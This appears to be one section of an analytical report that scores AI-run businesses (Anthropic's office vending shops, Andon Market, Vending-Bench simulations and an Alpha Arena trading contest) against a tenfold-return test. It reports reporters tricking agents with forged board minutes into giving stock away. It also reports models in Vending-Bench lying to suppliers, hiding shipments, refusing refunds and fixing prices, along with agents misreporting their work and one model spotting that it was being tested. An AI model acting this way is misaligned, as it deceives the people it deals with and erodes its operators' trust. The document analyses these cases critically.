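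The shop stayed within the law partly because people corrected it. A product engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to sign. Another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until another colleague objected. These employees may have had no part in running the experiment, in which case their warnings do not count as interventions.

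The clearest intervention followed a vote on what to name the chief executive. Claudius misunderstood the vote and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the real chief executive. The people running Project Vend took back control and gave the job to Seymour Cash, as they had planned. The ban on interventions is therefore the first rule that phase two fails.

Staff also made decisions that the strict rules would leave to the agent. They opened the shops in New York and London because employees there felt left out, and they kept changing the model, tools and instructions during the experiment. A research team should make such changes, but because of them nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the agent. The rules would have allowed the same tools as part of the harness if the operator had added them before the start and then left them alone.

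Andon Labs' purchases also affected the profits. Tungsten cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after it bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on them in-house. The machine's cost, minus its resale value at the end, is subtracted from the score, as are the wages of anyone who operated it.

### Why a weekly profit does not give a multiple

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results from March to December 2025 as showing sharp losses in April and May and steady profits from October. Anthropic was slightly more cautious, writing that weeks with a negative margin were "largely eliminated".

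A margin is the profit on a sale as a share of its price. A stress ball that costs the shop $6 and sells for $10 would have a margin of 40%, which is about what Clothius earned on its stress balls, according to The Decoder. Its branded hats sold at a loss of about 50%. A weekly margin is the same calculation for a week's sales. It measures the share of customers' money the shop keeps, not how much money the shop started with.

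At a 50% margin, the shop would have made $7,500 by meeting its quarterly target. That is a gain of 7.5 times a $1,000 stake in three months, most of the way to tenfold, but only 7.5% of a $100,000 stake. Anthropic has not said how much money the agents controlled during the second phase, or whether it added any when new shops opened, so nobody outside the company can calculate a multiple.

Weekly profits also have to make up for earlier losses. A shop that loses $100 a week for ten weeks and then earns $60 a week for the next ten is still $400 down. Profits compound only if the shop can use them to sell more, which is hard with a single office fridge. Such a shop can have a healthy margin every week while its account grows by the same small amount.

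Without a stake or a closing balance, the shop can only be scored by estimating how much of the test's full $900,000 gain it made. If it had hit its $15,000 target in both the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and every dollar had been profit, it would have gained $30,000, or 3.3% of the full gain. With a 50% margin, this falls to 1.7%, and staff and model costs would lower it further.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

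In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the reporter who hosted it, described the experience in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached and had no sensors, so Stern stocked it and logged its contents by hand. The agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

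Anthropic wanted the reporters to attack the shop, and nearly 70 joined its Slack channel. One sent more than 140 messages to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and the agent made everything free for what was meant to be a day. Then a colleague invented a company rule against charging, and the agent set all its prices to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, which it also gave away.

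After a week, the organisers switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It held firm for a while. Then the first reporter produced a fake company document and fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour Cash's powers. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them and made everything free again.

PYMNTS reports that the business "ended more than $1,000 in the red". Stern gives that figure for an earlier point, just after the first round of giveaways, and adds that the newsroom returned the PlayStation. The headline of Stern's article, as recorded in AI Incident Database's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), puts the loss at "Hundreds of Dollars". "In the red" could mean either a loss of $1,000 or a balance of −$1,000.

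| Reading of the result | Closing value | Raw multiple | Share of the required gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost hundreds of dollars, at least $200 | $0 to $800 | 0 to 0.8 | −11.1% to −2.2% |
| Lost more than $1,000 | below $0 | below 0 | below −11.1% |
| Balance below −$1,000 | below −$1,000 | below −1 | below −22.2% |

The smallest loss is the most likely, because a refund on the PlayStation would have cut a loss of just over $1,000 to hundreds of dollars. Counting model fees and staff time would make the results in all three rows worse. The first rule the run fails is the one on interventions, because the organisers replaced the model and added a manager partway through, and returning the PlayStation corrected one of the agent's mistakes. The PlayStation must also have cost far more than $80, so someone presumably approved the order.

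Petersson and Backlund disagreed on The Cognitive Revolution about how much a test as hostile as the machines in AI companies' offices shows about ordinary trade. Petersson thought their simulated shop was a better guide to how an agent would do with customers who did not know that an AI was in charge. Backlund expected people to try to trick any agent they could chat with. Backlund's view seems closer to the conditions of the tenfold test, because an agent with $100,000 and a public email address would attract fraudsters with more to gain than the office machines' customers.

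### Could a person do much better?

By June 2026, Petersson was much more positive about the original vending machine. He recalled that after six months it was doing so well that it became a bit boring (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). A year after the start, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He estimated that AI was zero years away from running a vending machine business, two from running something like Walmart and five from health care.

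Other accounts give the claim some support. Anthropic's chart fits the six-month part, although it stops in December 2025. A Latent Space host called the machine profitable in the June interview, and neither founder disagreed, but nobody gave a figure. Backlund added that the newer models were better at avoiding prices that were too low, and that Seymour Cash now handled new projects while Claudius dealt with daily requests. The agents could also buy from Amazon themselves through a web browser, which Anthropic had not allowed in the second phase, so there was one fewer point where a person could refuse a purchase.

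The evidence from outside the office is mixed. Before a conference where Petersson spoke, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested another of his company's agents, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for the event. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, unlike the agent that had accepted the fake board minutes. But it also lost track of several orders, recorded unbought items as bought, and rushed to order everything the night before. Petersson said it was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

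He was also less confident about Andon Labs' simulated shop, telling Latent Space that models were still "way worse" there than a decent human. Both statements can be true because a skilled manager can earn much more in the simulation, while an office fridge has so few customers and products that an average manager and an excellent one may end up with similar profits.

Andon Labs has not published a comparison with a human manager, so the claim is plausible but untested. A fair test would give a person the same fridge and customers for several months and count everything each side used as an expense, including the person's wages. Ten hours of work a week at $25 an hour would cost $3,250 a quarter, or 43% of the $7,500 that Seymour Cash's targets implied. After wages, a person might well do no better than the agent, and neither would come close to turning $100,000 into $1 million.

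## Scoring Andon Market, a street shop that started with $100,000

Andon Market is a small boutique in San Francisco that an AI agent called Luna has managed since it opened on 10 April 2026. Andon Labs, the company behind the office vending machines, gave Luna $100,000, the starting amount in Suleyman's test. Five months later the account held about $60,000, a raw multiple of 0.6. Andon Labs almost certainly pays some of the shop's bills from its own funds, which would make the true score lower.

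### What Luna decides and what people do

Petersson and Backlund, Andon Labs' founders, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put the money in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit, according to a New York Times report republished as The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store* describes as very capable but cheaper than Anthropic's top model at the time. Because Luna was not asked for a tenfold return, it had no reason to take the risks that reaching $1 million might require, but it has not made a profit either.

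Luna did much of the work that Suleyman described in 2023. It researched the neighbourhood, chose the stock (candles, books, board games and art prints), haggled with suppliers, set the prices and designed a smiling-moon logo. It found a painter for the mural and ordered internet, rubbish collection and a security system. It also advertised for staff, received more than 100 applications, interviewed about 20 people and hired two. The founders only observed the hiring, according to *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026).

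Some of Luna's decisions wasted money. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it kept buying candles. Within two weeks of opening, it had muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including late ones that left nobody to open the shop.

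People did all the work that required physical presence or a signature. Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and opened the bank account, all of which the strict rules allow. It also legally employs the attendants, who open the shop, stock the shelves and watch for shoplifters. That counts as ordinary labour, though one attendant, store lead Felix Johnson, described a larger role. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

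Andon Labs also took part in business decisions, and its staff approve significant purchases. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it takes large spending, policy changes and new opening hours to a "board" of Andon Labs employees. One of them, Leah Stamm, questioned Luna's repeated orders of bottled water, and Luna cancelled them and offered free tap water instead. Luna's answers need some caution, since it had earlier falsely told NBC News that it had signed the lease and ordered tea. If the water story is accurate, the run broke the rule against interventions within weeks.

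A better-documented intervention came in August, over a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Suleyman's "minor human oversight" would cover the review, but prompting Luna to deal with a problem it had ignored for months goes beyond approving its decisions.

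Neither episode is likely to have changed the balance by more than a few thousand dollars, so the loss still reflects how well Luna did with a great deal of freedom.

### The balance from April to September

| Date | Reported figure | Balance it implies | Raw multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | $100,000 stake | $100,000 | 1 |
| Late April | $13,000 lost (The Star) | $87,000 | 0.87 |
| About August | "down $62,000" (Entrepreneur) | $38,000 | 0.38 |
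| Mid-September | $60,000 left (Slashdot) | $60,000 | 0.60 |

The $13,000 loss in April was probably not an ordinary loss, because much of the money was still held in unsold candles and books, which have some resale value. Leib reports that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth of goods, a difference of $13,000. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes the same sum as money that Luna had "spent". Since stock spending minus sales accounts for the full $13,000, the figure leaves out rent and wages.

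The August and September figures conflict, because a shop that makes no profit cannot go from $38,000 to $60,000 in a month unless somebody adds money. Entrepreneur was relaying a New York Times report, and "down to $62,000" most likely became "down $62,000" along the way, since a balance of $62,000 in August fits with $60,000 in September. The larger loss might instead include bills that Andon Labs paid separately. The scores below use the September figure because it is more recent and is a direct report of the balance. It is also second-hand, since Slashdot was quoting a reporter from the local news site SFGATE.

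### Who pays the rent, the wages and the model

The rent almost certainly does not come out of the $100,000. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, Johnson said the shop's backers would cover rent and operations for three years so that the AI could learn without pressure to make a profit. The account also fell by only $27,000 between late April and mid-September, or about $5,700 a month, which is less than the rent alone. If Luna had been paying the landlord, the shop's sales would have had to cover wages, new stock and every other bill, with about $1,800 a month to spare. That is hard to believe, because the SFGATE reporter found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon.

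Luna also could not have afforded this shop by itself. The three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, comes to $270,000, or 2.7 times the stake, and even one year costs $90,000. An agent free to choose its own business would probably have sold online, as Suleyman assumed in the original wording, but the founders had picked the premises before Luna made its first decision.

It is less clear who pays the wages. Andon Labs is the legal employer, and Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* adds that its staff sort out problems such as how to pay workers for shifts that Luna cancels unexpectedly. The company could still charge the wages to Luna's account. The opening hours on Andon Market's website add up to 56 a week. At $22 an hour, the lower of the two rates reported in April, one attendant for those hours costs about $5,300 a month. That is close to the $5,700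 the account was losing, so the wages may come out of it, but buying stock could explain the fall equally well.

The model's cost is the least certain of the shop's expenses. Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs handles all the computing, but it is unclear whether Luna's account pays for it. SFGATE reported that the shop's revenue lagged far behind the cost of its tokens, without giving an amount. If sales had continued at April's rate of about $150 a day, the tokens would have cost more than $4,600 a month. Axios calls Andon Labs an arm of Anthropic, which might suggest that the model is free, but Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* lists it as a start-up with ten staff. The strict rules count the model at public prices in any case.

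### The score in September

The score depends on which bills Andon Labs pays separately. The table covers the shop's first five months and leaves out any rent paid before it opened.

| Costs paid outside Luna's account | Amount | Earned multiple | Share of the required gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.60 | −4.4% |
| Rent | $37,500 | 0.23 | −8.6% |
| Rent and one attendant | $64,200 | −0.04 | −11.6% |

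The middle row is the safest estimate, since there is good evidence about the rent and much less about the wages. Model fees would lower the multiple if Andon Labs pays them, and so would the hours Stamm and her colleagues spend on the shop. Unsold stock would raise it, by 0.15 if everything Luna had bought by late April were still there and a buyer paid the full $15,000. None of these corrections would bring the multiple close to 10.

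To be on schedule to grow tenfold in 12 months, by April 2027, the shop should have had about $261,000 after five months. Even with the whole lease to reach $1 million, it should have had $138,000 by that point.

Andon Market only partly meets the announcement condition. The stake, the model and the kind of business were public when the shop opened, but Andon Labs did not set an end date for scoring it. The founders plan to keep the shop going for the full three years.

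### What $500 a day would pay for

By Luna's accounting, the shop has to make around $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. "Make" could mean sales or profit on the goods, which are very different amounts. Luna told Sherwood News it was aiming for an average margin of around 35%. Its one example was a tungsten cube that cost $162 and sold for $225, a margin of 28%.

If Luna meant $500 of sales a day, the shop would sell about $15,200 of goods a month, and a 35% margin would leave $5,300, enough to pay one attendant and nothing else. If Luna meant $500 of profit on the goods, the shop would have $15,200 a month to spend. Rent and one attendant cost about $12,800, so $2,400 would remain for power, internet, payroll taxes and the model. Earning $500 a day on the goods is a sensible break-even point for a shop that pays its own rent, but it requires sales of about $1,430 a day.

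The shop's sales in April were about $150 a day, so it needed to sell either three or nine times as much to stop losing money.

Growing the stake tenfold is much harder than breaking even. A gain of $900,000 over the 36-month lease averages $25,000 a month after all costs. To cover rent and one attendant as well, the shop would need a profit on goods of $37,800 a month, which takes $108,000 in sales at a 35% margin, or about $3,550 a day. That is roughly equivalent to selling one of the shop's $28 logo mugs every four minutes, eight hours a day, for three years.

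The strict rules would require the same gain within a year, or $75,000 a month. Sales would have to reach about $8,250 a day, equivalent to a mug every 98 seconds. Customers pay by telling Luna over a telephone what they are buying, so the checkout might not keep up even if there were enough demand. Luna could get around this limit by selling online or opening more shops, and it has talked about renting out the back room. But the street shop would then be a small part of the business.

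After its losses so far, the account holds $60,000 and has to grow 16.7-fold to reach $1 million. If the closing date were April 2027, it would have to grow 49% a month for seven months. Over the remaining 31 months of the lease, it would have to grow 9.5% a month, compared with 6.6% at the start. If the account instead keeps falling by $5,700 a month, it will be empty in the summer of 2027, almost two years before the lease ends.

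That would still be a slower decline than some of the vending agents had. Petersson told NBC News that those agents largely failed to notice when they were close to bankruptcy and kept buying, while Luna seemed to have a better grasp of how much money it had. The figures partly support him, since Luna spent a net $13,000 in two weeks to fill an empty shop and then lost less than half that amount each month.

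### Publicity and the telephone checkout

The *New York Times* ran a front-page story on Andon Market within weeks of its opening, and the shop's website advertises that story along with coverage from NBC News and USA Today. An ordinary shop would have to pay a great deal for this much attention, so the April sales probably overstate what Luna could achieve without it.

But attention does not always lead to purchases. A visitor named Elliot Lee told Axios that he had come to test Luna's limits, and he tried unsuccessfully to bargain over a $75 hoodie. An attendant told Sources that trying to get a discount was the most consistent thing customers did. When *IEEE Spectrum* spoke to Johnson an hour into a shift, two customers had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers without buying anything.

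Luna has also given away merchandise for publicity. Its first customer, Petr Lebedev, asked for a discount because he might make a YouTube video about the visit, and Luna gave him a sweatshirt worth around $70. At a 35% margin, the sweatshirt would have cost the shop about $45, and the shop would need $130 of other sales to earn that back.

Thirteen days after Andon Market opened, Luna conceded in the blog post *On Running a Real Business* that novelty brings people in once and that quality has to bring them back. The shop was empty when a reporter visited one afternoon in September, which suggests that quality has not done so yet, although one visit is a small sample.

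Other features of the experiment reduce sales. The founders deliberately left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna. Customers also have to call Luna to pay, though Sources notes that the checkout has no technical need for a phone call. When the SFGATE reporter wanted an Olipop, a brand of soda, he could not pay Johnson and had to call Luna, which misheard the name and told him that the shop did not sell lollipops. Andon Labs chose these handicaps, so it would be unfair to blame Luna for every sale lost to them. Removing them would probably help only a little, because the shop has so few customers.

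The strict rules deduct nothing for free publicity, because customers who read about a shop spend real money there. But the publicity limits what a good result would prove, because a city's tenth AI-run boutique would have to attract customers with its candles and other goods, without the news coverage the first one gets.

### The founders' reply

The SFGATE reporter thought the experiment was not set up to produce proper results. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a stunt whose only clear purpose is to market the start-up behind it. The founders say profit was never the goal. They told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they did not want to build a chain of AI-run shops, but to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. Petersson told Leib that running the shop early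 would reveal failures that developers could remove from later models.

This reply is believable because Andon Labs makes its money testing models for AI companies before release. Barmann may also be right, since a famous shop is good advertising for a testing company. The shop's losses and rent came to about $77,500 over five months, which is not much for a safety experiment that is also an advertisement.

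The reply also weakens the result as evidence of what an agent can earn. Johnson told Axios, "We're not pushing sales." An owner who needed the money would have put up price tags, let the attendants take payments and replaced a worker who was late for most shifts. But Luna chose the stock and the prices, and the SFGATE reporter's main complaint was that there was nothing useful to buy.

The founders also expect better models to fix much of this. In April Luna predicted a profit within three months. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders thought that unlikely but considered a profit feasible later in the lease, because they planned to keep switching to the best model available. Luna did not make a profit in those three months. Backlund told Leib that Luna could do each task individually but might lack something more strategic. That is harder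 to improve than a bad memory or a muddled schedule, though the office vending shops did get better with newer models and tools.

A street shop may gain less from a better model than a vending machine. Petersson told Lichtenberg that agents do best in simple operations, and the shop and Andon Labs' café are messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators. The promised switch also seems to have been slow, since in August Stan still described Luna as running on Sonnet 4.6.

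Changing the model partway through would also make it harder to tell which model earned the score, as it did in Project Vend. The fairest solution would be to start again. Andon Labs could top the account up to $100,000, name the new model, set a closing date within 12 months and charge the rent to the account. Rent would take $90,000 of the $100,000, so an agent would be wise to give up the shop if it were allowed to.

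Andon Labs has other businesses that might eventually produce scores. Its café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, is known for odd orders. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The café has no multiple without a stake and a balance. In September the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, so that other people can have an agent run theirs. If many of them do, and publish their accounts, there could soon be hundreds of AI-run businesses to score.

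## Why simulated shops can pass tenfold and still not count

Many AI agents have grown their money more than tenfold in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. Andon Labs built it before installing real machines in offices. By September 2026 the leaderboard for its second version, Vending-Bench 2, listed 63 models, and the best model since then has multiplied its starting money by 33. None of these results meets the strict rules, and similar models have lost money in real businesses.

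### How the simulated shop works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, waits a few days for delivery, then has the goods moved into the machine and sets the prices. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can skip to the next morning at any point. If it cannot pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends.

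Language models play the suppliers. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which an agent had to write to real wholesalers. OpenAI's GPT-4o then made up a plausible reply from facts about the company that a search tool had found online.

The customers are a formula. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a base number of daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. The simulation adjusts the result for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, then adds some random noise. Leaving those adjustments out, the simplest form of the calculation is:

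units sold = base sales × (1 + elasticity × price difference as a share of the reference price)

Suppose a can of soda has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.50, 25% above the reference price, the machine sells 10 × (1 − 0.375), or about 6 cans. If each can costs the agent $1, its daily profit falls from $10 to about $9.40. An agent that knew the three numbers could calculate the best price, $2.17, which no real shopkeeper can do.

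Vending-Bench 2 is harder than the original. Suppliers may overcharge or swap the goods, deliveries arrive late, trusted wholesalers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The scoring is also stricter, because it counts only the money in the bank after a year, while the original also counted unsold stock at its wholesale price.

### Which scores exceed ten

No model in the original paper came close to a tenfold return. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,217.93 over five runs, a raw multiple of 4.4. Its worst run finished with $476 and no sales. In that run, the agent tried to stock the machine before its order arrived, decided that the business had failed, and declared it closed. When its account was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as theft.

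The human baseline was $844.05, or 1.7 times the starting balance, but it comes from one person who had never seen the task before and got through only 67 simulated days in five hours. That person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, whereas every model's results varied widely.

Scores are much higher now, even though the simulation is harder. The top two scores in this table come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a mid-November report by a Chinese AI news outlet, which also gives the score for Fable 5.2. The others come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

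| Model | Average balance after a year | Raw multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

Subtracting model fees would not move the leaders across the tenfold line. A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees, which lowers its multiple from 31.0 to 29.4. Subtracting the fees may count some of the cost twice, because the simulation already charges the agent $100 per million tokens it writes, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

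The second version has no measured human result. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, or 126 times the stake, by earning about $206 a day for 302 days. This estimate is a weaker benchmark than a person's actual score would be. If it is roughly right, Gemini 4 Carbon made about a quarter of what a strong human strategy could.

### What the strict rules object to

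The simplest objection is that the money is not real. Nobody would pay anything for a balance in a simulation, so its closing value is zero. A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra cost Andon Labs $810 and earned it nothing.

The modelled demand is a problem even if the goal is only to measure how good an agent is at business. A formula generates customers every day, so the agent never has to make anyone aware of its shop. The agent may also know the formula. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it was in a test and recalled from the published paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure.

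Fable 5.2 suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaining customers were part of the exam, and this suspicion seems to have done more harm than good. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than other models for the same goods. Andon Labs thought its reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor score.

The agent also has few costs. The daily fee comes to $730 a year, about a tenth of one month's rent at Andon Market, and the simulated helper who restocks the machine is unpaid. If the agent had to pay the helper $22 an hour, the lower wage reported at Andon Market, for ten hours a week, Gemini 4 Carbon would finish with $5,044, barely above the $5,000 it needs to reach tenfold.

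The small stake matters even more than the missing wages. If the agent had to buy its machine at an invented price of $4,500, its stake would be $5,000, and a profit of $15,984 would give a multiple of only 4.2, even if the machine kept its full value. With a stake of $100,000 and the same single machine, the multiple would be 1.16. More starting money does not seem to help much. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini $2,500 instead of $500, it sold only slightly more, and the results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

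The number of attempts is a smaller problem. There have been more than 300 simulated years, with at least five runs for each of 63 models, and the strict rules would not let an operator pick the best one. But luck cannot explain the high scores, because Andon Labs publishes averages, and in September each of the top ten models averaged at least 14 times its stake. The remaining concern is that a developer can practice by running a simulation privately as often as it likes and adjusting the model or harness each time, which would be expensive with $100,000 of real money.

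### Lies, cartels and refunds

Some high scores came partly from conduct that would be dishonest, and in some cases illegal, in a real shop. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up.

Claude Opus 5.5 lied by this definition when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35. The new supplier matched the false price, which saved the agent 26% per can. In another run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments, wrote this into its notes as a policy, and refused most refunds. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had also avoided paying refunds, according to TechRadar's *Claude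 surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

Other models fixed prices with rivals, which is a crime in the United States. This happened in Vending-Bench Arena, a version where several agents run machines at the same location, so it did not raise the scores in the table. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

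An agent can score highly without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra reached 31 times its stake, and Andon Labs found that it never lied. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A scorer could deduct the unlawful gains from each run, because the logs include every email. A real supplier might have checked a false quote, or stopped dealing with the agent after catching it in a lie.

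### The same models with real money

Only one of these comparisons uses exactly the same model in both settings and a run of more than a day. The others compare closely related models or use a very short real trial.

| Simulated year | Raw multiple | Real business | Raw multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 19.3 | Claude Fable 5.2, five online businesses, 77 hours | 0.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.0 | GPT-6.2 Astra, five online businesses, 77 hours | 0.91 |
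| Gemini 4 Carbon | 33.0 | Gemini 4 Neon, five online businesses, 77 hours | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promoting a health app, 24 hours | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Andon Market, five months | 0.60 |

The first three real results come from Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs' experiment with 15 online businesses. They cover three days, which is too short to compare fairly with a simulated year. A simulated vending agent would also be down at that point, having bought stock and sold little of it. Andon Market had five months, but it is a street shop.

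Even with these caveats, the gap between simulated and real results is wide. Grok 4.5 made 7.8 times its stake in simulation, but in the 72-hour trial by Bottleneck Labs, it collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a technology forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. None of the seven agents in that trial earned revenue from outside customers. Most slept for most of the trial, and one running on Meta's Muse slept for over 40 hours in a row. An agent in Vending-Bench can wait until morning with a single command, but in a real three-day trial that wait uses up a third of a day.

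### Easy simulations or bad businesses

One explanation for the gap is that the tenfold mark is easy to reach in Vending-Bench 2. An agent needs only $5,000, or 8% of the $63,000 estimated for good play. Competition makes little difference. When GPT-6 Sol shared a location with Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, its average balance fell by 27%, to $10,530, but that was still 21 times its stake. Simulated businesses are not easy in general. Models have not mastered Vending-Bench 2 if the $63,000 estimate is fair, and most leading models struggle in *CEO-Bench* (2026), which has them run a company for 500 simulated days.

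The other explanation is that the real trials put the agents at a disadvantage. Project Vend's shop served people who enjoyed tricking it, and Andon Market's founders chose expensive premises and left off the price tags. Make Me a Million-Bench barred agents from contacting strangers, required them to deliver within 24 hours, and let them sell only things that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

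Fable 5.2's sales figures allow a rough estimate of how much these conditions mattered. Faisal reports that it turned 1.7% of its ad clicks into sales, against about 4% for a typical human-run business. Its five businesses brought in $697.91 and lost $1,013 in total. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,642, and the loss would have been about $69, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. A typical seller would probably not have made a profit in those 77 hours either, but most of Fable 5.2's loss came from being worse at selling, so the conditions explain only part of it. This estimate is based on 11 sales and could easily be well off.

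Running a real business also involves tasks that Vending-Bench leaves out, such as proving who you are and deciding whether you may sign a contract. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away a Santa actor it could have served in time. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one.

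The biggest difference is probably where the customers come from. A vending machine in a busy place has people walking past it, both in the simulation and in an office. Anthropic's office shops became profitable in most weeks once their agents had better models and tools, which suggests that some of the skill carries over from simulation. Andon Market and the online businesses, which did worse, had to attract their own customers. This explanation doesn't clearly fit every failure. Gemini lost $6,000 running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm before GPT replaced it, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, but it is unclear how much of that loss was due to a lack of customers.

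Andon Labs has started to build "digital clones", which are simulated copies of a real business at a particular moment. ZenML presents them as a compromise between artificial tests, which a model may recognise, and real trials, which nobody can repeat under identical conditions. A clone of Andon Market could also help explain the gap between simulated and real results. If the same agent made money in the clone while the real shop stayed empty, the simulated customers would be the most likely reason.

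## Scoring language models in live trading contests

The best known live trading contest is Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 ran twice in late 2025. Nof1 gave every model the same instructions and published the balances as they traded. The two winners gained 22% and 12% in about two weeks, but the entrants as a group lost around 30% of their money each time.

Trading contests are easier than shops to run without human help, but it is also easier to do well in them by luck. A score therefore means little without an estimate of how well a trader with no skill would have done.

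### How Alpha Arena works

In the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange whose trades outsiders can check, and told them to maximise profit. The models traded perpetual futures on Bitcoin and five other cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow a coin's price and never expire, and traders can use them to bet that the price will rise (going long) or fall (going short). Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the contest's design.

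These contracts allow leverage, which means holding a position worth more than the money behind it. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the limit as 20 times that money. Forty hours into the season, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and bought 0.62 of a bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth about $67,000. Bitcoin rose 2.8% to Claude's target of $111,000 in less than 16 hours, earning Claude about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of its account. If the price had instead fallen 3.8%, the exchange would have closed the position to stop the losses from exceeding the money behind it.

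Every two to three minutes, the harness sent each model recent prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, along with its balance and open positions. The model replied with an action (go long, go short, hold or close), a size, a confidence score and an exit plan with one price for taking profits and another for cutting losses. The models had no news, no web search and no record of their past decisions. Claude reviewed its bitcoin position 443 times in a row and held it each time.

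Nof1 says nobody intervened after the contest started, but people had already shaped the strategy. In trial runs, the models traded so often for tiny gains that fees dominated their results. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require exit plans, encourage fewer and larger positions, and allow leverage. It also found that several models misread prices listed from newest to oldest, even when a note explained the order. The strict rules allow all this tuning as part of the harness.

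### Season 1: two gains and four large losses

Sources give two sets of closing balances. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the standings that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives dollar gains and losses that match Sina's percentages.

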